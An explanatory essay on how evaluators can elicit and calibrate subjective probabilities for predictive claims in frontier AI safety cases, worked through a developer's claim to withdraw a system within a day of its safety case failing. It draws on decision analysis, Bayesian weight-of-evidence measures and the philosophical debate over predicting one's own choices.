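# Eliciting subjective probabilities for predictive claims in safety cases

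## Safety cases and the predictions inside them

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and in the last few years AI developers have begun to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of a safety case concerns past events, such as tests or audits, but some of its claims are forecasts. For example, a developer may claim that it will take its AI system offline within a day if the system turns out to be unsafe. No test result available when the developer makes this claim can settle whether it will do so. Anyone relying on the claim needs some idea of how probable it is. One way to get this is elicitation, a planned procedure for asking experts for their subjective probability, which is their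 degree of belief in the claim as a number from 0 to 1.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before they spread, developers in industries such as energy and transport typically showed that their products followed a set of design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about whether its system was safe. A safety case is instead an argument that the system's risk is acceptable, and it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. For an AI system, these include who has access to it and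 which safeguards are running.

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. For AI, the decision is usually whether to deploy. Feakins and colleagues object to this because safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system retires. Some developers are now moving to earlier decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, while treating full safety cases as an aspiration. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the readers would be the company's own senior managers, each with a veto over the run. A later OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),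 lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases improve safety. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effect and that critics say safety cases create false assurance, though most practitioners think they work.

### How the parts fit together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which a claim is a statement about the world and the top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. In this case, the top-level claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

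Nobody can test that claim directly, so the template breaks it down. One kind of argument step, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Goemans and colleagues split cyber risk into novel attacks and conventional ones, which resemble known attacks. They then split conventional attacks into specific dangers, such as the system enabling a technical non-expert to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Another kind of step, substitution, replaces a claim that is hard to check with a similar one that is easier to check. The developer replaces the claim about infrastructure with one about the system's score on exercises in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. The breakdown ends with a leaf claim, which evidence supports directly. Here, the leaf claim is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

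Each step depends on an assumption, which a side-claim states explicitly. Splitting attacks into conventional and novel requires the side-claim that these categories cover every attack that matters, which is true by definition. Moving from infrastructure to exercises requires the side-claim that the exercises are representative of real attacks, which is much less certain.

A specific reason for doubt is called a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a demonstration that the system does find weaknesses in real infrastructure. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as proof that the evaluators ran the test behind the exercise score badly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports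 the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the score may be accurate but prove little if the evaluators, under commercial pressure, picked exercises at which the system does poorly. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them. Under its rules, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets, and every claim above it, unsupported.

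### The seven-day claim

A developer cannot write a test for a kind of attack that no one has yet imagined, so Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for novel attacks after deployment and respond when they appear. Their claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks therefore rests on evidence of three arrangements: monitoring of the system and the wider threat landscape, a protocol for revising the safety case in response to what monitoring finds, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline promptly if the case is failing.

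Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters: harm could come faster than the people monitoring can notice and respond to it, and developers have strong incentives against the most extreme responses, shutdown and withdrawal from the market. They answer neither, adding only that a full safety case should set out mitigations. They also point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source system offline, because others can copy and redistribute it, so the emergency protocol is only worth discussing for systems the developer still controls.

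Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template from the safety-engineering side: it places evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. The complaint seems fair. Three documents describing what a company intends to do are a long way from "no risk". Barrett and colleagues had already filled in some of the missing steps, and in doing so they turned a general intention into claims with deadlines. In their version, the longest time needed to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline is seven days. Three sub-claims support this:

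- Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- The revision protocol ensures an updated safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the AI system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The last of these is the withdrawal claim.

The sub-claims of one, five and one days establish the seven-day claim only with a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. If the revised case waits over a weekend for a meeting, for example, all three sub-claims can be true and the seven-day claim false. Adding the side-claim makes the step deductively valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so all the uncertainty is in the premises.

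The choice of seven days connects to another part of the fragment, where Barrett and colleagues claim that a novel AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. They base this on the fact that no past novel attack caused a larger loss in the seven days after its detection. If the withdrawal came late, this evidence would no longer support the limit on harm.

Barrett and colleagues label all these specifics hypothetical, including the one-day deadline, and do not present the fragment as a strong argument. The deadline is still a good example because it has a date, an actor and an outcome that an observer could check.

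### When the evidence settles a claim and when it does not

To express how well a piece of evidence supports a leaf claim, Barrett and colleagues use P(C|E), the probability of claim C given evidence E. In plain words, it is how strongly someone should believe the claim once they have seen the evidence. A high value does not by itself show that the evidence was any good, since the person may have believed the claim all along. For this reason Assurance 2.0 also compares P(C|E) with P(C), the probability before the evidence came in. Two of its measures of the weight of evidence are the difference and the logarithm of the ratio:

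$$Eells(C,E) = P(C|E) - P(C), \qquad Keynes(C,E) = \log\frac{P(C|E)}{P(C)}$$

The withdrawal claim shows why the comparison is useful. Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure that a company would withdraw its system in time, and the company then successfully rehearses its emergency protocol. A company that would act in a real emergency might pass such a rehearsal 95% of the time. But a company that would stall might pass it 85% of the time, because it gives up almost nothing by switching off a test deployment. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's probability becomes (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85), or about 0.72, which is roughly two percentage points higher than before. An evaluator who reported only the 0.72 would make the rehearsal look like much stronger evidence than it is.

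How easy it is to estimate P(C|E) depends on the claim. In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, the claim is that the AI system did not score above the apprentice baseline during evaluation, and the evidence is a checked record of the result. The claim follows from the evidence, so they set P(C|E) to 1. A grading error is always possible, which is why Goemans and colleagues ask for a secondary review of the results, but 1 is a sensible rounding. Their other example is the withdrawal claim, which does not follow from the evidence even if the emergency protocol is clear and its rehearsal flawless. The evaluator still has to forecast whether executives would take a system down as the protocol requires, knowing what they would lose.

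The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects safety cases for AI to include evidence about the AI company's internal organisation, which is at least relevant to such a forecast. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists structured expert judgment as a type of evidence to use where empirical results are incomplete. Assurance 2.0 is little help here. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby seem to leave the values to experts without describing how to produce them, and that they give no threshold for sufficient weight.

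Many claims in a real safety case fall between the examples of a recorded score and an executive decision. The most common is probably that a test result will hold in real use. For example, the side-claim that the hidden-string exercises are representative does not follow from the score, so it would be a mistake to set its probability to 1, but it is not much of a forecast either. How well the exercises track a system's usefulness to an attacker depends largely on the exercises and the system as they are now. A developer can investigate this, for example by measuring how people of different skill levels perform on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in such a study may lack a real attacker's motivation, but more and better experiments would still reduce the uncertainty.

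Barrett and colleagues place a side-claim with nearly the same wording under the withdrawal claim, that the successful test of the emergency protocol is representative of real-world conditions. Here, though, the defeater is evidence that the company will not follow the protocol under pressure. Further rehearsals would do little to answer it because they leave out the pressure. Saying that the test is representative means predicting how executives will behave in a real emergency, so the side-claim contains the forecast it was supposed to support. An evaluator who distrusts the executives could mark down the withdrawal claim, the side-claim, or both, but marking down both would count the same doubt twice.

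So it is useful to call a claim predictive only if its truth depends on a future event or decision. Uncertainty alone is too broad a criterion, because it would include every imperfect measurement. By this test, the claim about the exercises is an uncertain generalisation from a sample, while the claim about the emergency test is predictive, whatever its label in the diagram.

### A probability in a claim and confidence in a claim

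Safety claims often contain probabilities of their own, which can also be confused with a reviewer's confidence in the claim. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, sketch a safety objective under which a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. A reviewer's confidence that a system meets this objective is a separate number from the one in ten million.

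Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. Records show that 1 in 20 of the forecaster's past predictions of sun was wrong. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting and its reasoning, and Barrett and colleagues want the corresponding figure for a safety case. A developer predicting its own first emergency withdrawal has no such record to count, so the analogy somewhat overstates how well a safety case can support that figure.

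The two numbers also trade off. A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk and accept lower confidence in that claim, or make the weaker claim that harm above some amount has at most a given probability and support it with more confidence. In the running example, an evaluator might believe with probability 0.8 that "the developer will withdraw the system within a day", or with probability 0.95 that "there is at least an 80% chance that the developer will withdraw the system within a day". The 0.8 is the evaluator's degree of belief, while the 80% is part of the claim, which the developer has to defend with evidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating a probability within the claim when the aim is to argue strongly for that probability.

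The template by Goemans and colleagues contains no such numbers. Its claims are binary, and the authors leave assigning probabilities to future work. Barrett and colleagues set P(C|E) at 0.6 for detection within a day, 0.9 for revision within five days and 0.8 for withdrawal within a day. They assume these values to illustrate their calculations, so the 0.8 is not evidence of what any developer would do. They also built a panel of language models to estimate probabilities, but they report its estimates for the template's defeaters and none for the withdrawal claim.

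## What the claim predicts, and on what condition

Barrett and colleagues assumed a probability of 0.8 for the withdrawal claim, which states that the developer will take the AI system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. To replace that assumption with a real estimate, an evaluator first has to define the claim's terms. Two experts could agree on everything the company would do in an emergency, expecting it to take a week to understand the problem, then close public access within hours but leave the system running for its own engineers. One could still give the claim 5% and the other 95%, because they differ about when the day starts and what counts as offline. Averaging their answers would produce a number with no clear meaning.

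### A question that a clairvoyant could answer

Decision analysts check for this problem with the clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984) describes it as a step to take before asking anyone for a probability. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, and the question passes if the clairvoyant could give the outcome without asking for clarification. Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". In his later teaching, the clairvoyant knows every fact but has no judgment, so a question fails if answering it requires judging whether something is reasonable or serious.

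The withdrawal claim fails for this reason. Its deadline runs from the moment the top-level claim becomes false, and the top-level claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A clairvoyant without judgment cannot say what is unacceptable. The clairvoyant also cannot determine the risk by seeing every future attack, because a dangerous system could go a year without attacks if nobody happened to misuse it.

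Suppose the evaluator sets a threshold for unacceptable risk, so that the top-level claim becomes false at a definite time. Read literally, the deadline starts then, for instance when a stranger publishes a tool that makes the system much better at breaking into networks. This reading makes the claim hard to believe, because the developer would have to notice the tool, understand it and switch the system off within a day. It also sets no deadline if the system was too risky from launch and the developer's tests missed this, because the top-level claim would then never *become* false.

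The clock could instead start when someone notices the problem, but then the start date depends on who that is. An outside researcher might describe the problem online on Monday, an engineer at the company might read the post on Tuesday, and the managers might accept on Friday that the problem is real. A clairvoyant who knew all these dates would still have to ask which one starts the clock.

The one day allowed for withdrawal could also start when the developer concludes, in a revised safety case, that the top-level claim no longer holds. Only this reading fits the schedule, because Barrett and colleagues allow one day for detection and five for revision before withdrawal. If the day started when the risk changed or when someone noticed the change, the developer would have to take the system offline before finishing the revision, and the total would be one or two days instead of seven.

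Starting the clock at the revised safety case gives the clairvoyant a dated document to look up, but it also lets the developer control when the clock starts. Managers who do not want to withdraw the system can delay the revision by asking for more analysis, or narrow the scope of the safety case until its top-level claim is true again. An evaluator can limit this by letting an outside reviewer start the clock too.

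"Offline" is just as vague. The developer could close public access while its own staff keep using the system, or it could switch off only one feature, such as the ability to run code. Which of these is enough depends on the harm. The seven-day claim is meant to limit how long attackers can use the system, so the developer has to close every route they could use, including copies hosted by other companies. Whether internal use must also stop is harder to decide, because most attackers would need to steal an account to get access, but a malicious employee would not. A strict definition also lowers the probability of withdrawal, since the developer would have to give up more.

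Here is one version of the question that passes the test:

> Suppose that during 2027 the developer's safety committee, or the outside reviewer named in the safety case, gives the developer a signed finding that the top-level claim does not hold. Within 24 hours of the developer first receiving such a finding, will every copy of the system on the developer's own or contracted servers stop answering requests from anyone except the investigators listed in the emergency protocol, and not resume until the outside reviewer signs a statement that the claim holds again?

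The clairvoyant can answer the question from signatures, delivery times and server logs, without judging whether the risk is unacceptable. The committee and the reviewer still have to make that judgment. An evaluator could reasonably choose another period or allow internal use, but should make these choices before asking for a probability and give every expert the same wording.

The new question covers only what happens after someone signs a finding that the risk is unacceptable, whereas the original claim, though vague, is about dangerous systems. If the reviewer is slow or timid, the developer could respond perfectly to every finding while a dangerous system stays online for months. So the safety case needs a separate claim that findings come promptly when the risk becomes unacceptable. The monitoring claim in Barrett and colleagues' fragment covers only part of this, because it concerns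 detecting novel cyberattacks. The top-level claim could also fail if the system helps with conventional attacks, and nothing in the fragment ensures that anyone would notice that within a day.

### Cases that test the wording

The developer of an open-weight system has published the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) and cannot recall them. The answer to the rewritten question could still be "yes" if the developer shut down its own service while thousands of other copies kept running, so a high probability would be misleading. Changing the wording to "every copy anywhere" would make the question relevant to harm again, but the answer would almost certainly be "no", so forecasting it would not be useful. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed system.

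Partial restriction is likely to be more common. The developer might block requests related to hacking, or limit access to customers it has vetted, and call this a sufficient response. That could be right if the restriction removes the danger, but whether it does is a judgment, so the clairvoyant cannot use it. The rewritten question therefore counts any partial restriction as a "no". An evaluator who thinks this too strict can write a second question that lists the restrictions that would count, and ask for both probabilities. If full withdrawal is on that list, the second probability cannot be lower than the first, so the evaluator can quickly check whether an expert has understood the questions. The developer could also withdraw the named system but move its customers to a slightly retrained version with the same abilities. To close this loophole, the definition of "the system" has to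 include any version built from the same weights.

A false alarm is a finding that later turns out to be mistaken. On the literal reading, a developer that left its system running would have done nothing wrong, since the top-level claim was true all along. The rewritten question treats the finding as real, which makes sense because the developer has to decide before it knows whether the finding is correct. It doesn't settle what happens if the reviewer retracts the finding after ten hours and the system never went down. The evaluator can void the question in that case and wait for the next finding, as long as the rule is written down beforehand and only the reviewer can retract a finding. Otherwise a committee under pressure could sign a finding and cancel it the same day.

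A failure that nobody discovers produces no finding, so it never triggers the rewritten question. Under the literal reading, it would count as a missed deadline, and probably a bad one. An evaluator can count undiscovered failures under either the monitoring claim or the withdrawal claim, but should count them only once. Leaving them out of both would make the safety case look stronger than it is.

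### Why a failure is evidence about the developer

The withdrawal claim is conditional. It concerns what the developer would do if the top-level claim failed, and at the time of the forecast no failure has come to light. Write *A* for timely action, *F* for the failure and *E* for the evidence about the developer. The evaluator then needs

$$P(A \mid F, E),$$

the probability of timely action given both the evidence and the failure. In the notation P(C|E), which Barrett and colleagues use, the failure is hidden in the wording of C. It is easy to overlook there, and an expert who does so will picture the company as it is today, with no emergency, and estimate how likely such a company is to act. That estimate will usually be too high, because a failure is more likely at some developers than at others.

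An example shows the size of the effect. Its numbers, like those for drills later on, are invented. Suppose 90% of developers are well run. Each has a 2% chance that its top-level claim fails and, if it does, a 95% chance of acting within a day. The other 10% are badly run, with a 20% chance of failure and a 40% chance of acting within a day. An evaluator cannot tell which kind of developer produced the safety case. The average chance of acting within a day is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.895.

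Now take 1,000 developers in these proportions. Among the 900 well-run ones, 18 have a failure, and about 17 of those act in time. Among the 100 badly run ones, 20 have a failure and 8 act in time. So there are 38 failures and about 25 timely withdrawals, which is a proportion of about 0.66:

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 \times 0.40}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.20} \approx 0.66$$

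The probability falls from 0.895 to 0.66 only because, after the failure, the evaluator should put the chance that the developer is badly run at about 53%, up from 10%. The failure doesn't make any developer in this example behave worse.

The seven-day claim is about how fast the developer responds once an attack has occurred, so the probability to use is 0.66. Logicians often treat an if-then statement as an either-or, which here would be "either there is no failure, or the developer acts in time". Only about 13 of the 1,000 developers have a failure and miss the deadline, so the claim's probability on this reading is about 0.987. That figure is correct for that reading, but it is high mostly because failures are rare and owes very little to the emergency protocol.

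The drop depends on how much more often badly run developers fail. If their chance of failure were 4% instead of 20%, the probability of timely action given a failure would be about 0.85, not far below the average of 0.895. If well run and badly run developers failed equally often, a failure would be no evidence about management, and the probability would stay at the average. An evaluator who has no idea how much the failure rates differ should at least try several values.

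Discovery also affects the estimate, because the rewritten question starts from a finding and well-run developers presumably find more of their own failures. Suppose they find 90% of them while badly run developers find 30%, and no outside reviewer makes up the difference. About 22 of the 38 failures then lead to a finding, 16 of them at well-run developers. The probability of timely action given a finding is about 0.80. But if an undiscovered failure counts as a missed deadline, the probability of timely action given a failure is only about 0.47. The developers behave the same way in both calculations, and the results differ only because the clock starts at a different point, so the wording has to be settled before the probability is estimated.

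The type of failure also matters. We learn a great deal about the developer's management if the top-level claim fails because staff skipped half the tests, but little if it fails because an outsider invents an attack technique that no one could have foreseen. An expert who gives one probability for "a failure" has some mixture of these in mind, and probably has not said what the mixture is. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein warn that people's probabilities usually rest on unstated assumptions, such as, in business, that there will be no major strike, price control or war. When such an event upsets the forecast, the expert feels little surprise, because allowing for it never seemed part of the job. They recommend making the assumptions explicit, asking for a probability under each set of them, and separately asking, possibly of a different expert, how likely each set is.

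For the withdrawal claim, an expert could split failures into those that surprise everyone and those that follow from the developer's neglect. If the expert gives 0.9 for timely action after the first type and 0.5 after the second, and thinks the two types are equally common, the combined probability is 0.7. These numbers are no more certain than a single guess, but someone who disagrees can see which one to dispute. Because the forecast is conditional on a failure, no one can check it against an outcome if no failure ever occurs.

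### How much a successful drill adds

The remaining condition is that the developer has successfully tested its emergency protocol, which serves as the evidence. Passing a rehearsal like the one that moved an evaluator from 0.70 to 0.72 adds little, even if the rehearsal is somewhat better at distinguishing developers that would act from those that would not. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a probability of 0.60 to the developer acting in time after a finding, and a developer that would act passes a shutdown drill with probability 0.95, while one that would not passes with probability 0.80. The overall probability of a pass is then 0.89, and a pass raises the evaluator's probability to 0.57/0.89, or about 0.64.

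The Eells measure (the difference) is 0.04, and the Keynes measure (the logarithm of the ratio) is about 0.03 with base-10 logarithms. For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate the Keynes measure for an expert who moves from neutral about a claim (represented as 0.5) to confident (0.9). They get 0.26, about nine times the drill's value, and call it "rather lukewarm".

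A drill tests ability: whether the switch works, whether the staff on duty know whom to call, and how long the steps take. It costs too little to test willingness, so an unwilling developer passes nearly as often as a willing one. A measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking puts this comparison directly:

$$Good(C,E) = \log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Here ¬C means the claim is false. The measure is the log of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. For this drill it is log(0.95/0.80), or about 0.07. It would be zero if both kinds of developer passed equally often.

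A failed drill, by contrast, would lower the evaluator's probability that the developer would act from 0.60 to about 0.27, because a drill fails with probability 0.05 at a developer that would act and 0.20 at one that would not. Drills are therefore worth running even though passing one proves little. But the evaluator needs to know about the failures. If a developer reports only its successful drills, or repeats a drill until it succeeds, a reported success is even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

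Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and apply the measures of weight to the second kind. Here, something measured would be that public access ended 40 minutes into a drill, and something useful would be that the developer will withdraw its system in an emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines instead, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Drill records have a similar gap. Developers hold drills when nothing is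 wrong, so the records contain no case in which following the protocol meant a substantial loss for the developer.

When new information arrives, such as the result of the drill, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein advise calculating the new probability instead of asking an expert for it directly. In their example, a company had strong reasons to expect high demand for a new product, but revised its forecast to low demand after a slightly unfavourable market test, although such tests had been poor predictors in the past. It would have done better to ask for the probability of each level of demand before the test, and for the probability of the test result at each level, and then to calculate the revised probabilities from these.

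A standard example about medical tests shows how wrong the direct answer can be. One percent of a population has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Only about 9% of those who test positive have the disease. Bloomfield and Rushby report that when psychologists ask people for this probability, the average answer is 85%. They favour the explanation that people are expressing how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and they find this reassuring because it suggests that humans have a natural sense for weighing evidence. For an evaluator who needs a probability, it is more of a warning, because an expert impressed by a well-organised drill might answer 0.85 and mean only that the drill went well.

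Asking for the same quantity in two ways can expose such a mistake. The Keynes measure has a second form, the logarithm of P(E|C)/P(E), which by Bayes' theorem must give the same value. Suppose an expert says that the drill raised the probability of withdrawal from 0.60 to 0.80, which is a Keynes measure of about 0.12. If the same expert thinks that a willing developer passes 95% of the time and that developers in general pass 89% of the time, the second form gives about 0.03. At least one of these judgments has to change. The evaluator can't tell which from the comparison, but knows to ask the expert about them next.

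### Evidence that would count for more

Repeating the same drill would add little. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rules of probability to show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not surprising if the claim is also true. They therefore recommend evidence of a different kind. After many successful software tests, for example, an analysis of the code adds more than another test. A developer that has passed one drill is likely to pass the same drill again whether or not it would act in an emergency. If the probability of passing again is 0.99 for a developer that would act and 0.97 for one that would not, a second pass raises the evaluator's probability only from 0.640 to about 0.645.

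Better evidence of willingness has to be something an unwilling developer would be unlikely to produce, and the most obvious way to arrange that is for the developer to lose something by producing it. One option is an unannounced drill on the live service that cuts off paying customers. Better still would be a past withdrawal that the developer carried out at a real loss before anyone forced it to. The table compares these with the scheduled drill, starting from 0.60 each time. The probabilities are again invented, and the measures use base-10 logarithms.

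| Evidence | Probability if the developer would act | Probability if it would not | New probability of timely action | Eells | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled drill, passed | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Scheduled drill, failed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.33 | −0.34 | −0.60 |
| Unannounced live drill, passed | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Past withdrawal at a real loss | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

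A past withdrawal is the strongest evidence in the table because a willing developer is six times as likely as an unwilling one to have one on its record. Still, a willing developer has only a 30% chance of having one, since most will never have had the occasion. The absence of a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of unwillingness, lowering the probability that a developer is willing from 0.60 to about 0.53.

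The table also shows a problem with using the Keynes measure as a pass mark. Since no probability can exceed 1, a claim that starts at 0.60 can never score more than log(1/0.60), or about 0.22. Even proof that the developer would act would fall short of the 0.26 that Bloomfield and Rushby call lukewarm, a figure that assumes a starting probability of 0.5 and does not carry over to others. Good's measure has no such ceiling because it depends only on how well the evidence separates willing developers from unwilling ones, so it is the better guide for choosing what evidence to collect. The Eells measure is easier to explain to a decision-maker who wants to know how far the probability moved. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any numerical score a rigid criterion, and recommend experimenting with the numbers to improve what remains a human judgment.

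A costly past withdrawal is evidence only about the company's managers and finances at the time. If the company has since replaced its leadership, or come to depend on one system for most of its income, a developer now unwilling to withdraw a system could well have the same record. The 0.05 in the table would then be too low, and the evaluator would have to raise it, which would make the past withdrawal count for less.

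## Predicting a decision that the developer itself will make

A developer may be able to take its system offline within a day, fully intend to, and still not do it. A shutdown drill is mainly evidence that the developer is able to, and a written emergency policy is mainly evidence that it intends to, but the withdrawal claim is about what it does. For an evaluator, it helps to estimate these separately. Once someone has signed a finding that the system is unsafe,

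$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{intends} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{able, intends}),$$

where "intends" means that the managers still plan to follow the protocol when the finding reaches them. With invented values of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.85, the product is about 0.70. Even if further drills proved beyond doubt that the developer could act in time, the result would only rise to 0.72. (The formula leaves out a developer that had no intention of withdrawing but does so because a regulator forces it to, which would add a little.)

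Money affects the last factor most. An executive may approve the protocol in January and learn in June how much a day offline costs in refunds and lost customers. Withdrawal also means admitting that the safety case was wrong. Its benefit is that it prevents attacks, mostly on strangers, but nobody can identify the prevented attacks afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues listed these incentives as a defeater and left it unanswered. When Barrett and colleagues put the defeater to their panel of language models, worded as "Developers are disincentivized from shutdowns", the average answer over ten runs was 67%. That number is hard to use, because the incentive almost certainly exists and an evaluator needs to know how often it prevents a shutdown. The 67% does not imply that the developer has a 33% chance of withdrawing.

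### Can people assign probabilities to their own choices?

The executive who will make the decision is the obvious person to ask for a probability. But some philosophers argue that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that people cannot sensibly assign a probability to an act while they are still deciding whether to do it.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, objected to decision theories that assign probabilities to acts. One of his arguments is that these probabilities play no part in the decision. A decision-maker considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, then chooses the act she likes most, without considering how likely she is to choose it. Nobody could work out that probability from her choices or preferences either.

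His other argument is about betting. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the odds at which she would accept a small bet on it. Suppose an executive is offered a bet that pays if she shuts the system down. She can make sure that she wins, so her answer shows only whether the winnings are enough to make shutting down her favourite option, not how likely she thinks a shutdown is.

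Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases the betting argument on two premises. The first is that someone who is really deciding must regard each of her options as possible, and the second is that her probabilities are the rates at which she would bet. Suppose the executive prefers withdrawing the system to leaving it on, and can buy a ticket that pays $100 if she withdraws it. She should buy at any price below $100, because she can then withdraw the system and collect. Her betting rate is therefore 100%, so by the second premise she is certain that she will withdraw. By the first premise, leaving the system on is then no longer an option, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi considers this fatal for any theory of rational choice, because such a theory is meant to pick out the acceptable options from the available ones. He avoids the problem by not letting her assign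 a probability to her own choice. He grants that she could have one without contradicting herself, provided she doesn't use it to calculate expected values, but he calls it "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* is the best-known criticism of this view. His most damaging objection to the second premise is that a bet can change the thing it is about. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice interferes in a similar way, so a betting rate of 100% doesn't show that the person is certain. Levi himself makes his argument conditional on equating betting rates with how certain a person is. In reply to Spohn's first argument, Hájek says that people can have probabilities that play no part in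 their decisions.

Hájek also gives positive reasons for letting people assign probabilities to their own choices. People who are deciding are uncertain about what they will do, and probability is the standard way to express uncertainty. They also have evidence, such as their past choices and a slight inclination one way that nobody else can detect. And a ban on these probabilities would rule out others. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying. Similarly, a developer that could not assign a probability to its own withdrawal would have trouble assigning one to the harm that withdrawal is supposed to prevent. Hájek finds the ban especially implausible for groups, which we often describe as having beliefs and making decisions, and a company is such a group.

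The strongest objection to Hájek concerns how people know what they are about to do. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. If the owner also asked whether he *expects* to order toast today, he could only answer by making up his mind. Hájek is right that the guest knows better than anyone what he will eat, but he knows it by deciding, not from extra evidence about himself. Liu and Price add that the dispute is partly verbal. Someone who was 70% sure what they would do before deliberating can still remember that figure, and philosophers can disagree about whether to call it a probability the person still holds.

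For a safety case, the timing of the question matters more. When the developer writes the case, nobody has signed a finding, so the executives are not yet deciding whether to withdraw anything. Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own acts when they are not deliberating about them. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that Spohn's principle is best read as covering only acts a person can perform now, not those that become possible later. So a developer can forecast its own withdrawal on either side of the dispute, as long as it does so before the emergency. Once the executives are meeting to decide, the objection to asking them for a probability applies.

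Outside evaluators face less difficulty, since both sides accept that onlookers can assign probabilities at any time. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random. If true, this would rule out certainty for outside evaluators too, but they could still give a probability of 0.8. Hájek makes a similar point about a lottery with a million tickets, where he can give every ticket a probability without predicting which one will win.

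### Promises and forecasts

An executive asked for a forecast may answer with a promise instead. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. A bookmaker should set the odds from that 30%. It also seems irrational for the runner herself to believe that she will stick to the training, but it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to do it while expecting to give up. Vavova compares her with a runner who would certainly train but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. The first runner would be making a mistake if she thought about her chances in the same way, because whether she trains is up to her.

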